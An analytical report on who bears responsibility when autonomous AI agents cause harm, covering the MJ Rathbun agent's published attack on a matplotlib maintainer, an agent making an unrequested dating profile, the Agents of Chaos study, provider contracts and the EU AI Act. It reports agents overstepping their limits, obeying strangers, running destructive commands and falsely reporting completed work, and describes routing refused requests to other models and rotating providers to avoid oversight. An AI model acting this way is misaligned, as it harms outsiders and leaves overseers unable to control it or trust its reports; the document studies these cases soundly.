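The premise about control and foresight is reasonable if it isn't too strict. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose near a playground chose to take the risk, so they can be responsible for a bite even if they didn't control the dog at that moment or foresee which child it would bite. In the same way, an operator who lets an agent publish without review can be responsible for a post she never imagined. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) judges foresight by what a reasonably informed person in the same role should have anticipated. Otherwise a party could escape responsibility by deliberately staying ignorant.

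This standard is more lenient toward early users of a new technology, who have little experience to learn from. Users have less of an excuse as incidents become public. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent that wrote angry blog posts after Wikipedia's editors banned it. Someone who has read about that agent can't be very surprised when their own does the same.

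The premise that no party has enough control and foresight has better support. Neither the provider nor the operator fully sees what the other contributed, and the harness developers may not know the agent exists. Testing the model alone doesn't solve this, because a harness can change how the model behaves.

But each party knows a lot in advance. The operator decides whether the agent gets an email account and whether it must ask before acting. Anthropic trains Claude for use in harnesses, and OpenClaw's own documentation describes the safety text in its prompt as advisory. These parties don't know which particular harm will occur, but they can be careless without knowing that.

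Burgess (2026) argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that responsibility doesn't disappear along the chain but ultimately rests with the agent's owner. In his Promise Theory, an account of cooperation between independent actors, nobody can make a promise on another's behalf. Whoever receives an offer decides whether to accept it, so responsibility moves downstream to the receiver. The harness doesn't have to run a command the model returns, and nobody forced the owner to use the harness.

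Burgess is right that an assembled agent contains several points where someone could have refused. But being able to refuse is of little use to someone who can't tell when it's necessary, and the owner often knows least about how the parts work. Burgess ends less firmly than he begins, accepting that there may be no traceable link between an agent's decision and any particular human, and that settling blame may require a compromise among several parties.

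Even if every party had only partial control, each could still be fully to blame. Suppose two people push a boulder onto a parked car, and neither could have moved it alone. Both are fully to blame, but the car's owner should be compensated only once. Spreading responsibility among many parties therefore raises the problem of how to divide the compensation, but it doesn't have to reduce anyone's blame.

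Some philosophers reject the worry. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no such gap, because people's ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new technologies. Peter Königs asked in 2022 why a gap would be bad if one existed. John Danaher argued the same year that gaps can be welcome when machines take over tragic choices that would weigh heavily on a person.

In answer to Königs's question, a victim usually wants the harm to stop, the record corrected and the costs covered. A well-funded scheme could do all of this without blaming anyone, but it would give operators little reason to be careful next time unless the careless ones had to pay for it. Danaher's point about tragic choices hardly applies to the incidents below, because deciding whether to insult a volunteer or create a dating profile is not a tragic choice.

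### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request with a small speed improvement. Willison (2026) recounts that the task was labeled "Good first issue" and that the account's profile was full of crustacean emoji, a common sign of OpenClaw. Shambaugh closed the pull request because he had written up the task to give beginners practice and because matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, responded by publishing a post of about 1,100 words attacking his character.

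In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. This second falsehood left no responsibility gap. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh considers this an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to be angry with, unlike in the case of the agent, MJ Rathbun.

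The operator came forward a few days later but stayed anonymous. According to the account Shambaugh quotes, they had set up an OpenClaw agent as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software. They ran it on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several providers so no one company could see everything it did. They told it to create its own scheduled jobs and to blog often. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it was published.

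The agent's SOUL.md called it "a scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, support free speech and not stand down when it was right. It also included a rule against being an asshole. The file contained no trick for getting around a model's safety training. Some lines have human spelling mistakes, and others read like a model's writing. OpenClaw's default file invites the agent to update it, and the operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared.

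Shambaugh, the victim of the attack, estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. These are careful judgements rather than measurements. GitHub's records show that the account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours in. The research and the long posts also came too quickly for a person working by hand. But these records don't rule out a private message from the operator, who had good reason to play down their own part.

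| Party | Supplied | Knew | Could have done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model providers | Several models, used in turn | That customers build agents, but not what this one was doing overall | Train models to refuse such posts during agent work |
| OpenClaw's developers | The harness and a default persona file that the agent may edit | That an agent could rewrite its own persona | Make approval of commands the default |
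| Operator | The task, the accounts, the blog and at least part of the persona | The instructions beforehand and the bad reaction afterwards | Read posts first, remove the attack, stop the agent |
| Shambaugh | Nothing | What the agent made public | Answer in public |

The operator's best defence is that nobody had seen an agent do this before. Shambaugh calls it the first case of its kind. A researched personal attack was perhaps hard to foresee, but the operator could have foreseen an offensive post about a real person, because they had given a combative persona a public blog, sent it to deal with strangers and told it not to ask first. The operator was careless if their account is true, and guilty of ordinary harassment if the agent was following their orders.

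After the attack, there is hardly any responsibility gap. The agent reported the negative reaction to the operator, who therefore had both the knowledge and the control that the argument requires. The operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's later apology, which began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

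The agent argued in a GitHub comment that an operator has less power over an agent than a boss has over an employee, since a boss can retrain or dismiss someone and an operator can only add a note to the prompt. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against putting much weight on it. The comparison is also backwards, because an operator can rewrite the agent's persona, cancel its accounts or switch it off at any time.

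The providers' share of responsibility is harder to assess, because the operator's account does not identify which model wrote the attack. Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if someone asked on their websites. If one of their models wrote it while running as an agent, that would be another example of safety training failing to carry over from chat. The model may also never have received anything that looked like a request for an attack. The operator rotated between models, which made it difficult to find out which company to ask.

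OpenClaw's developers could have required approval for commands by default. The agent published through GitHub's command-line tool, so that setting would have held the post for approval. An operator who told the agent not to ask would probably have turned the setting off, but that would have been a deliberate choice that others could point to.

Shambaugh thinks the exact degree of autonomy matters less than people suppose, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. That is true for the next victim, but the degree of autonomy matters a great deal when judging the operator, since ordering an attack is worse than failing to prevent one. Someone is to blame in both cases, and the remaining complaint is that this person cannot be held to account.

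### The MoltMatch profile

The harm was much smaller in the case of Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes how he set up an OpenClaw agent and, to explore what it could do, told it to join Moltbook, a social network for agents, and other platforms. The agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a site where agents look for partners on their owners' behalf, and began screening candidates. Luo was looking for love, but he said the profile didn't show who he really was.

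Luo gave the agent the instruction and the access. Taken literally, "other platforms" can include a dating site, though most people would expect an assistant to ask first. This is another case of unstated limits. Luo could have named the sites he meant, and a better-trained model might have checked with him. AFP doesn't identify the model or print the full instruction, so it's unclear how badly the agent misread him.

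Nectar AI, the company that ran this version of the site, could have prevented the mistake most easily. It had built a service where software enters people into a search for a partner, so it could easily have foreseen that some of them wouldn't know. One message asking each person to confirm their profile would have been enough. Nectar AI ran the site where the agent acted but isn't one of the four parties who build an agent, so an account of responsibility that looks only at those parties would miss it.

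AFP found a more serious case on the same site. The third most popular profile, "June Wu", used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia. She had no AI agent, didn't use dating apps and had not consented. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, told AFP that a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account that used her pictures. If so, a person stole her likeness and the agent only passed it on. She wanted the profile taken down, but AFP got no reply from the site, Nectar AI or X.

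David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, asked in the same report whether an agent misbehaves because of bad design or because its user told it to. Luo's case may involve a little of both. Krueger's question is mostly factual, and a saved record of the instruction and the agent's steps would help a lot in answering it.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

In both cases, the public depended on what the operator chose to reveal. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) gave researchers a better view by studying agents in a live laboratory environment. The agents had lasting memory, email accounts, file systems, a shell and access to the chat service Discord. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with them under friendly and hostile conditions. The study presents eleven cases, including leaks of sensitive information, destructive commands and the partial takeover of a system.

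Two findings bear directly on responsibility. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and in several cases an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system contradicted the report.

Suppose a colleague asks the server agent to delete an old backup. The agent does so without checking with its owner, then reports that it has only archived the files. The colleague, the owner and the provider each had some control over the deletion. The colleague is to blame if he knew he had no authority to ask. The owner put an agent with shell access into a chat that other people could use, and she could have restricted whose messages it acted on. The provider trained a model that didn't reliably distinguish the agent's owner from anyone else.

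The false report is more troubling because the server agent's owner would believe that her backup was safe and might lose the chance to recover it. MJ Rathbun's operator, by contrast, was plainly at fault after the attack because the agent had told them about the reaction. Of the three cases, the false report best supports the claim that an operator can lack the knowledge responsibility requires. It still doesn't excuse every operator. The owner could check the storage herself, and now that researchers have documented such false reports, an operator who relies only on the agent's report takes a known risk.

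The study also reports that unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. An owner's agent may then pick up behaviour from someone else's agent that she didn't write, install or approve. Flux, the Bau Lab agent that no person set up, raises a similar difficulty. But Flux still needs a computer to run on and a model to call, so whoever provides them can switch it off.

*Agents of Chaos* describes itself as exploratory. It establishes that these failures can happen in a realistic setting, but its eleven selected cases can't be used to estimate how often they happen. Responsibility was also unusually easy to assign in this setting, because the group of researchers was known and the log of their Discord conversations was published, whereas someone who receives a strange email from an unknown agent has no known group or published log to consult.

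### Recording who contributed what

Hu and colleagues want developers to build such records into every agent. They call this provenance, and they mean more than a log of actions. The record should make it possible to estimate how much each party contributed to a harm and what that party could have known at the time. Their measure of contribution compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise:

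```
contribution of a party =
      chance of the harm as events unfolded
    − chance of the harm without that party's relevant decisions
```

A party's share of responsibility is then proportional to its contribution, or zero if it couldn't reasonably have foreseen the harm. Anything left over goes to institutions, such as regulators and standards bodies, that could have prevented or absorbed the harm but didn't, so all the shares add up to 1.

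To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose investigators could rerun the MJ Rathbun episode 100 times, and the agent published an attack in 20 runs with its actual persona file but in only 2 with OpenClaw's default one. The operator's choice of persona would have contributed 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18 to the probability of an attack. If the investigators instead compared the actual operator with one who read every post and stopped any attack, the contribution would be 0.20. The result depends on which of the operator's decisions they replace, and with what. Choosing the replacements requires a judgement about how a reasonable operator behaves, which the parties would already be disputing.

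The formula also has trouble when two causes would each have been enough. If two malicious skills both send the same password to a thief, removing either one leaves the leak just as likely. Each author's contribution is then zero, so neither is held responsible. Investigators could fix this by removing both skills together, but the definition applies to only one party at a time.

The size of the leftover share is unclear too. Suppose the operator contributed 0.18 and a vendor 0.09, and both could have foreseen the harm. The definition makes the operator's share twice the vendor's, but it doesn't specify whether the shares are two-thirds and one-third, or 0.4 and 0.2 with 0.4 left for institutions. Hu and colleagues present the measure as a guide to what evidence to look for and don't expect perfect attribution. It is more convincing as that guide than as a way to calculate blame.

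They also ran a preliminary experiment on four sets of agent tasks. Their monitors learned from earlier runs to recognise when a new run was likely to fail, and did much better than random guessing. In a web-browsing test, for example, a badly chosen search query about a quarter of the way through a task signalled a failure risk of 0.51. Such a warning could help an operator step in early.

But a failed browsing task doesn't necessarily harm anyone, and the monitor's output doesn't show who is at fault. Hu and colleagues attribute the bad query to a skill developer who failed to limit searching, and another warning sign to a platform operator who failed to restrict navigation, but these are their own interpretations. To assign fault, someone first has to decide what a skill developer owes the skill's users, which can't be determined from a record of clicks.

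Their scheme assigns each component to the party that developed, deployed or maintained it. This is simple for a model but much harder for a persona file that both the operator and the agent have edited. Saved versions of MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md would have helped show when each line was written. An exact rerun would also require the right version of whichever model was in use that day.

Detailed records also cost money. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this cost would favour large companies, but reply that lack of trust holds agents back more. They compare agents with self-driving cars, which they say spread faster in cities that put safety and transparency first. This may persuade a company with agents to sell, but it gives a volunteer who publishes a skill for free, or an operator who would rather stay anonymous, little reason to keep records.

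Shambaugh didn't know the name of the agent's operator. He calls for rules that identify agents and tie them to their operators, and that platforms must enforce. He also suggested that the operator could prove ownership anonymously by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove control of the account, but not who wrote the attack. Model providers couldn't identify agents that run on open models on their owners' computers, so the websites where agents act would have to do much of the checking.

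Operators can delete or invent the records they keep. Shambaugh has pointed out that the operator's whole story, including the SOUL.md file, might be made up. The 59-hour timeline is more reliable because it came from GitHub's activity data. Shambaugh asked GitHub to preserve the account so that other people could examine it.

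## What contracts and model providers' rules require

An operator agrees to the model provider's contract and usage policy when she opens an account, and to OpenClaw's licence when she installs the software. These documents set out who has promised to pay for what and who can cut off the agent's access, though courts may not enforce every clause.

### Nine providers' terms

Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared the terms of nine AI coding tools. Treude drew the tools from an earlier survey of 90 coding assistants, checked the list against industry summaries, and kept those with public terms. Two researchers independently read the tools' 14 documents, in the versions online on 12 February 2026, and sorted the clauses by subject, such as ownership, liability and use of data.

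The providers' basic terms are similar. Users get the rights to the output and are responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. The providers differ more on indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses and legal costs, and on caps on what they will pay.

| Provider | How the terms allocate risk |
| --- | --- |
| GitHub Copilot | Users must ensure that suggestions break no law and infringe nobody's rights |
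| Replit | Users cover any loss Replit suffers from their use of the platform |
| Cursor | Users cover claims over unauthorised use, broken laws or content they submitted |
| JetBrains | Users cover claims about their inputs and outputs |
| Anthropic | Use is at the user's own risk, and liability stops at what the user paid or $100, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI | OpenAI covers business customers against some claims over output, unless they ignored its safety features |

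Google and Sourcegraph rely on more standard disclaimers. Evidence on Amazon's CodeWhisperer is limited because the only document examined was a 2023 service level agreement.

The table doesn't show which company is most generous, because Anthropic's cap comes from its consumer terms, OpenAI's indemnity comes from its terms for businesses, and several of the documents have changed since February.

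Treude mainly criticizes the terms for treating whatever an agent does as its user's own act, however much the agent decided by itself. That was reasonable when a coding assistant suggested a few lines and a programmer accepted or rejected them. Treude would rather separate responsibility for starting an action, approving the plan, carrying it out and putting the result into use. This would help when different people do these things. But when an agent runs unattended, often no one approved the step that went wrong, and the contract's drafters would still have to decide who is responsible for it.

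### Rules for people who build agents

Anthropic made its rule on agents more explicit in 2026. In May, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* required only that agentic uses comply with it. The current text makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they "build or deploy" comply, including when those agents act through tools, browsers or connected systems.

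A "user" here is anyone who submits input to Anthropic's products, from a software company to the customer of an app built on Claude. A module vendor and an operator can therefore both be users of the same agent, and the policy doesn't divide responsibility between them. Someone who writes a skill but never uses Claude is not a user. Anthropic has a separate policy for software in its own directories, but it doesn't cover skills published only on ClawHub.

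Anthropic requires consumer-facing agents that communicate directly with outsiders to disclose that they are AI. When Claude recommends whom to hire, whether to grant a loan or how to treat a patient, a qualified person must review the recommendation and have the authority to change it. For machinery that could injure someone, the equipment or a separate controller must enforce the operating limits independently of the model's output. Denying the server agent permission to stop machines follows the same principle, but Anthropic requires such independent limits only for physical equipment.

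Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* adds examples of banned conduct, including impersonating people without consent and using stored credentials to access someone else's account without authorisation.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban harassment and defamation. They also ban automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as housing, employment and insurance. Anthropic lets an agent pay an insurance claim without review where the law allows it, because the decision only benefits the claimant, but OpenAI lists no such exception.

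A company that gives others direct access to OpenAI's models needs prior approval. Just building a model into an app doesn't require approval, so a developer can release an agent without OpenAI examining it first. Until October 2022, developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve their applications. The following month, OpenAI replaced registration with monitoring.

OpenAI also sells its own agents, some of which it calls "dots". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what these agents do and share on their behalf. Users must set clear instructions and limits, review actions and communications, and watch their accounts if the agent makes purchases. The supervision has to be "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which leaves users some discretion. The server agent's operator is not going to read the transcripts of 1,440 heartbeats a month, but could restrict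 the agent's permissions and check a log. MJ Rathbun's operator supervised it much less, telling it to respond without asking.

For third-party apps connected to ChatGPT, the same terms warn users in capital letters not to enable an app unless they know and trust it. OpenAI may review these apps but accepts no obligation to do so. Users are therefore responsible for choosing safe modules, although the evidence on malicious skills suggests that most are poorly equipped to do this.

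### Following a loss through the contracts

Suppose the server operator hosts a charity's donation page on one of her machines as a favour. Her OpenClaw agent, using a GPT model, stops the machine to save money, and the charity loses $20,000 in donations.

The operator might first seek compensation from OpenAI, which she pays $50 a month for model calls. OpenAI's May 2025 business contract makes the customer solely responsible for all use of the model's output. OpenAI promises that the service will match its documentation and otherwise provides it "as is". Neither side owes the other for indirect losses, such as lost profits, except in cases like gross negligence. If she had a valid claim for a direct loss, OpenAI's liability would normally be capped at the $600 she had paid in the previous twelve months.

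She would get even less from OpenClaw's developers. The MIT licence supplies the software "as is", without any warranty, and excludes the authors' liability for any claim or damages connected with it. The licence also contains no rules about conduct. Its only condition is that copies keep the copyright and licence notice, so using OpenClaw to harass people does not breach it. These terms are normal for free software, and volunteers would probably stop publishing their code if they were liable for every stranger's use of it.

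The charity never accepted either document, so it could try suing OpenAI directly. But the operator has promised to cover OpenAI's damages and legal costs from third parties' claims related to her application, and the twelve-month cap does not apply to that promise. If her agent counts as an application, she could owe the full $20,000 plus OpenAI's lawyers' fees, while her own claim against OpenAI would be capped at $600.

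OpenAI offers protection in return, but only against claims that its service or output infringes someone's intellectual property. Its contract excludes claims that arise from combining the service with other companies' software, and its current service terms contain a similar exclusion for output. An assembled agent always involves such a combination, so its builder may lose the protection when it is needed.

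On paper, the operator bears nearly the whole loss. If she has no money or nobody can identify her, the charity bears it. A paid product such as HubSpot's Breeze improves the position somewhat, because HubSpot, rather than the operator, has the contract with OpenAI, and the operator has a contract with a company she can find. How much HubSpot would pay depends on its own terms.

### What a provider can see

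A provider sees whatever the harness puts into each call, and the model's reply. For the server agent, that would include the billing figures and the model's request to stop the machine.

The model provider would not see files that stayed on the operator's computer, the scheduler that woke the agent, or code inside a module. It would not know whether the command ran unless the harness reported the result in a later call, and it could not verify that report. The charity's donation page might never appear in the context. If the operator switched between providers, as MJ Rathbun's did, each would receive only some of the calls.

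The provider can connect calls from one account, but may still find it hard to recognise a harmful project from its parts. A request to look up a programmer's public comments is harmless in most contexts. It would look different to a provider that also saw a later request to publish an attack on him, but another provider's model may have handled that request.

A provider that hosts the harness has much more information. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes a service where OpenAI runs the harness that manages the agent's context and tool use over long sessions. Tool calls and results then pass through OpenAI's systems. The files the agent works on do too if the customer chooses a sandbox hosted by OpenAI. OpenAI would find it harder to claim ignorance of such an agent than of one running on a hobbyist's laptop.

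### Refusals, monitoring and suspension

Refusal training is the only control that works even if nobody at the provider knows about the agent, because it is built into the model that answers every call. But it is easy to get around, because the harness can send a refused request to a different model.

Both companies also monitor use. Anthropic may warn a user it suspects of breaking the rules, or slow, limit or end their access. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and lets users appeal. These measures apply to accounts, so if a vendor serves a thousand businesses through one account, suspending it stops all thousand agents. OpenAI's business contract partly addresses this by allowing OpenAI to ask the vendor to suspend a single offending user first.

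In November 2025, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, a toy maker whose talking teddy bear, Kumma, ran on GPT-4o. Testers from the American consumer group PIRG had reported that the bear told them where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics in detail. OpenAI said FoloToy had violated its policies. FoloToy withdrew the bear, reviewed its safety and put it back on sale later that month.

The case of the talking bear shows how enforcement can work when a commercial model runs inside another company's product, although the bear is not an agent with a persistent goal. Suspension quickly affected the company, which depended on one supplier. But the suspension became public only after outsiders had bought the toy, talked to it and published the results, even though OpenAI's systems had produced the bear's replies all along. Those testers could see that the product was for children, which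 is hard to judge from a stream of calls to the model.

### Anthropic's change to subscriptions

Prices can affect far more agents than suspensions do. On 3 April 2026, Anthropic announced that flat-fee monthly Claude subscriptions would no longer cover use through OpenClaw. The Next Web (2026) reported that the restriction took effect the next day and would extend to all third-party harnesses within weeks. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), people could still use the same Claude models in such harnesses but had to pay for what they used.

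Anthropic's reasons were cost and capacity. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, written by an analyst who used OpenClaw every day, reports that the company's email cited limited capacity and the need to put its own products first. A flat fee works if most subscribers use the model for only part of the day, but an always-on agent can call it day and night. The analyst found that his assistant would now cost $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 over 30 days, though he describes himself as a demanding user. The Next Web put the largest increases at 50 times the previous monthly cost.

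The Decoder reported that subscribers received a one-time credit worth a month's fee. Steinberger, by then at OpenAI, called the change a betrayal of open-source developers. Both had a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells a competing harness and OpenAI competes with Anthropic. By mid-May Anthropic had partly reversed the decision. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that paid plans would again work with outside harnesses, but with a separate monthly credit for that use.

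Anthropic did not present this as a safety measure, and it could make agents safer or less safe. An operator who pays for every call has a reason to run the agent less often, which leaves fewer chances for a rare error. But the operator also has a reason to choose a cheaper and perhaps less careful model, or the cheapest heartbeats, which run without AGENTS.md.

### How OpenAI secures its own persistent agents

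OpenAI also runs persistent agents internally, and its published guidance on securing agents like OpenClaw suggests what a careful operator does. OpenAI combines trusted control services, the sandbox from its coding agent Codex, automatic review, identities for agents, and observability (keeping enough records to see what an agent is doing).

Comparable measures for the server agent might be its own cloud account with narrow permissions, a sandbox, a second check before any irreversible action, and a log that the agent can't edit.

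The guidance describes one company's practice and is not a condition of using its models. It could still matter in a dispute over whether an operator's supervision was appropriate. A hobbyist can hardly be expected to do as much as an AI company's security staff, but a business that gives an agent access to customers' data would have more trouble explaining why it had followed none of the guidance.

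When OpenClaw runs an agent through the Codex harness, it lets the agent operate unattended by default, and operators can opt into reviewed approvals. In *OpenClaw Enterprise*, which introduces a version for businesses, Lin (2026) writes that most IT departments ban platforms like OpenClaw by default and that organisations first want a stronger common standard for security, safety and governance. Lin gives no figures and is promoting a product meant to solve the problem, but the claim is also an unflattering admission from OpenClaw's own side. The business version had not reached its 1.0 release in late September.

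### Models that run without the provider

A provider can monitor, charge for or suspend an agent's use of a model only if the agent's calls go through the provider. An operator can instead download a model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and run it on her own hardware. OpenAI then has no calls to monitor or charge for and no account to suspend. A licence can still forbid certain uses, but the developer is unlikely to learn of a violation unless someone reports it.

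A downloaded model comes with its refusal training, but the operator can weaken that training by training the model further, or download a copy that someone else has already altered. If she rents a server because the model is too large for her own computer, the hosting company can shut that server down, which gives the company some of the power that the model provider gave up.

This also weakens the rules for commercial models. If OpenAI suspends an operator's account, the operator can switch OpenClaw to a downloaded model and keep the same memory, skills, scheduled jobs and goal. The agent may then do the work less well, but OpenAI's rules no longer stop it from running.

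## How the law divides responsibility

Legislation and judge-made law apply even to people who never accepted OpenAI's terms, such as the charity whose donation page the server agent stopped. Some rules, such as the European Union's AI Act, set duties in advance and let authorities fine whoever breaks them. Others determine who pays after something has gone wrong.

### Roles in the EU AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It covers companies that offer AI in the EU, wherever they are based. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the Act divides duties among three roles. A model provider offers a general-purpose model. A system provider offers an application, which may contain someone else's model. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Most agents count as AI systems, because the definition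 covers software that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect its surroundings.

| Party | Likely role | Complication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI or Anthropic | Model provider | Also system provider for its own agents |
| HubSpot, for Breeze | System provider | None |
| OpenClaw's developers | System provider or component supplier | The software is free and comes without a model |
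| Author of a free skill | Component supplier | Almost no duties |
| Operator | Deployer | May also be a system provider, or exempt as a hobbyist |

OpenClaw fits these roles badly. Until an operator connects a model, the software can't infer anything, so it may not yet be an AI system. Even if it is, the Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to the transparency rules. Those rules include a duty to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, which could affect agents that write to strangers. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the transparency rules on 2 August, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

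The operator's position is also unclear. Someone who puts a system into service for their own use, under their own name, can count as its provider. An operator who combines a harness, a model and a dozen skills could therefore be both provider and deployer. But the Act doesn't treat a person whose use is purely personal as a deployer. MJ Rathbun's operator, who described the agent as a social experiment, might have had no duties as a deployer.

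Different authorities may also supervise different parts of the same agent. The European Commission's AI Office has exclusive authority over most systems built by the company that made the model, or by another company in its group, as with ChatGPT Agent. If an agent combines OpenAI's model with someone else's harness, the Commission supervises the model and a national authority usually supervises the system.

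### Why modules don't make a builder a model provider

A company that changes somebody else's model can become a model provider itself. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes the test as whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, the Commission uses computing power as an indicator:

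```
a builder becomes a model provider if
    compute used to modify the model
        > 1/3 × compute used to train the original
```

Suppose a company trained a model with 3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. A builder would have to use more than 10^25 operations for further training to pass the threshold. Someone who adds memory, a shell, 20 skills and a heartbeat does no training, so their total is zero. The heartbeats use computing power to run the model, but they don't change it. Most builders who retrain a model also stay below the threshold, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes passing it as exceptional.

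The indicator and the test behind it can give different results. The DrugAgent harness involved no training, yet it made GPT-5.2 far more likely to help with harmful requests, which is a significant change by most standards. Legally, the harness changed the system and not the model. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the upstream company keeps the duties for the model, and whoever builds the model into a system takes on the duties for the system. This is a sensible reading of the rules, but its weakness is that the duties for a system are light unless the system is high-risk.

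### When an agent is high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of eight sensitive areas, which include education, employment and the justice system. An agent that monitors a small website's server bill is in neither group. If the operator told the same agent to rank job applicants, it would be doing high-risk work with the same model and harness.

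This makes the provider's stated intention important, but a general-purpose agent has no single intended use. In draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues summarise, the Commission proposed treating general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer would not be enough if the provider's materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, a vendor couldn't exclude hiring in its terms and then advertise a template for sorting CVs.

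The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the eight sensitive areas, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real, though her complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

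Most systems on the market before those dates will come under the new duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. That rule suits a product with fixed versions. But an OpenClaw agent may gain a skill every week and rewrite its own instructions, and it isn't obvious which of those changes would count as changes in design.

### Changing what a system is for

Under Article 25 of the Act, a company can take on a provider's duties for a high-risk system by selling the system under its own brand, modifying it substantially, or putting an ordinary system to a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The operator who has her agent rank applicants has done the last of these.

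Under the rules as revised by the Omnibus, the original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system but has to help the new provider. It must disclose known limitations and failure modes, give targeted access for testing, and hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance. It has none of these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

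A clear exclusion can therefore keep a vendor's product out of the high-risk category, provided the rest of the vendor's materials are consistent with it, and free the vendor from helping a customer who ignores it. That customer then has all the duties of a provider without a right to the information needed to fulfil them. This may be fair to a vendor that gave an honest warning, but it does nothing to protect the job applicants.

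Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider will get. Suppliers who publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so the author of an open-source skill doesn't have to sign anything. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. Since the Omnibus, breaking either of these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

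The exemption is understandable, because many volunteers would probably stop publishing if the law required agreements from them. But it leaves the new provider responsible for a skill whose author does not have to tell her anything about it.

### Testing models with their tools

Companies that offer the most capable models have extra duties concerning systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that could spread through the many products built on one model. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to meet these duties. Signatories must test their models in ways that show what the models can do in practice, including with tools and surrounding software. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of studying a model as it pursues a goal over many steps, not just its answers to single requests.

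This is the part of EU law that best fits the evidence that tests of a bare model don't predict how an agent will behave. But its scope is narrow. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An agent that deletes a customer's files is unlikely to count as a systemic risk. A provider also can't test its model in every harness, and operators may later install skills that didn't exist when the model was tested.

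According to the introduction to the Omnibus, following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, under which authorities would assume that the company has complied. Providers may still rely on an approved code to show compliance. Gardhouse and colleagues overstate the Code's legal weight when they write that following it does create this presumption.

The Code also covers the division of responsibility, but only within the model provider. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance. No comparable provision covers how OpenAI, OpenClaw and an operator should divide those jobs.

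### Where the scheme fails

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents break the Act's assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its level of risk stays fairly stable afterwards, and that a different person fills each role. An OpenClaw agent, for example, can write its own skills, and its operator may also be its vendor.

Gardhouse and colleagues' most convincing criticism is that a model provider can't foresee risks that arise only with a particular harness and set of tools, while the operator knows the setting but little about the model. The Act tries to close this gap by making providers disclose what they know. Disclosure doesn't help much when nobody has the relevant knowledge, and it leaves the problem of many hands largely unsolved. Gardhouse and colleagues also point to the United States, where some software companies have passed risk management on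 to users who had little practical control.

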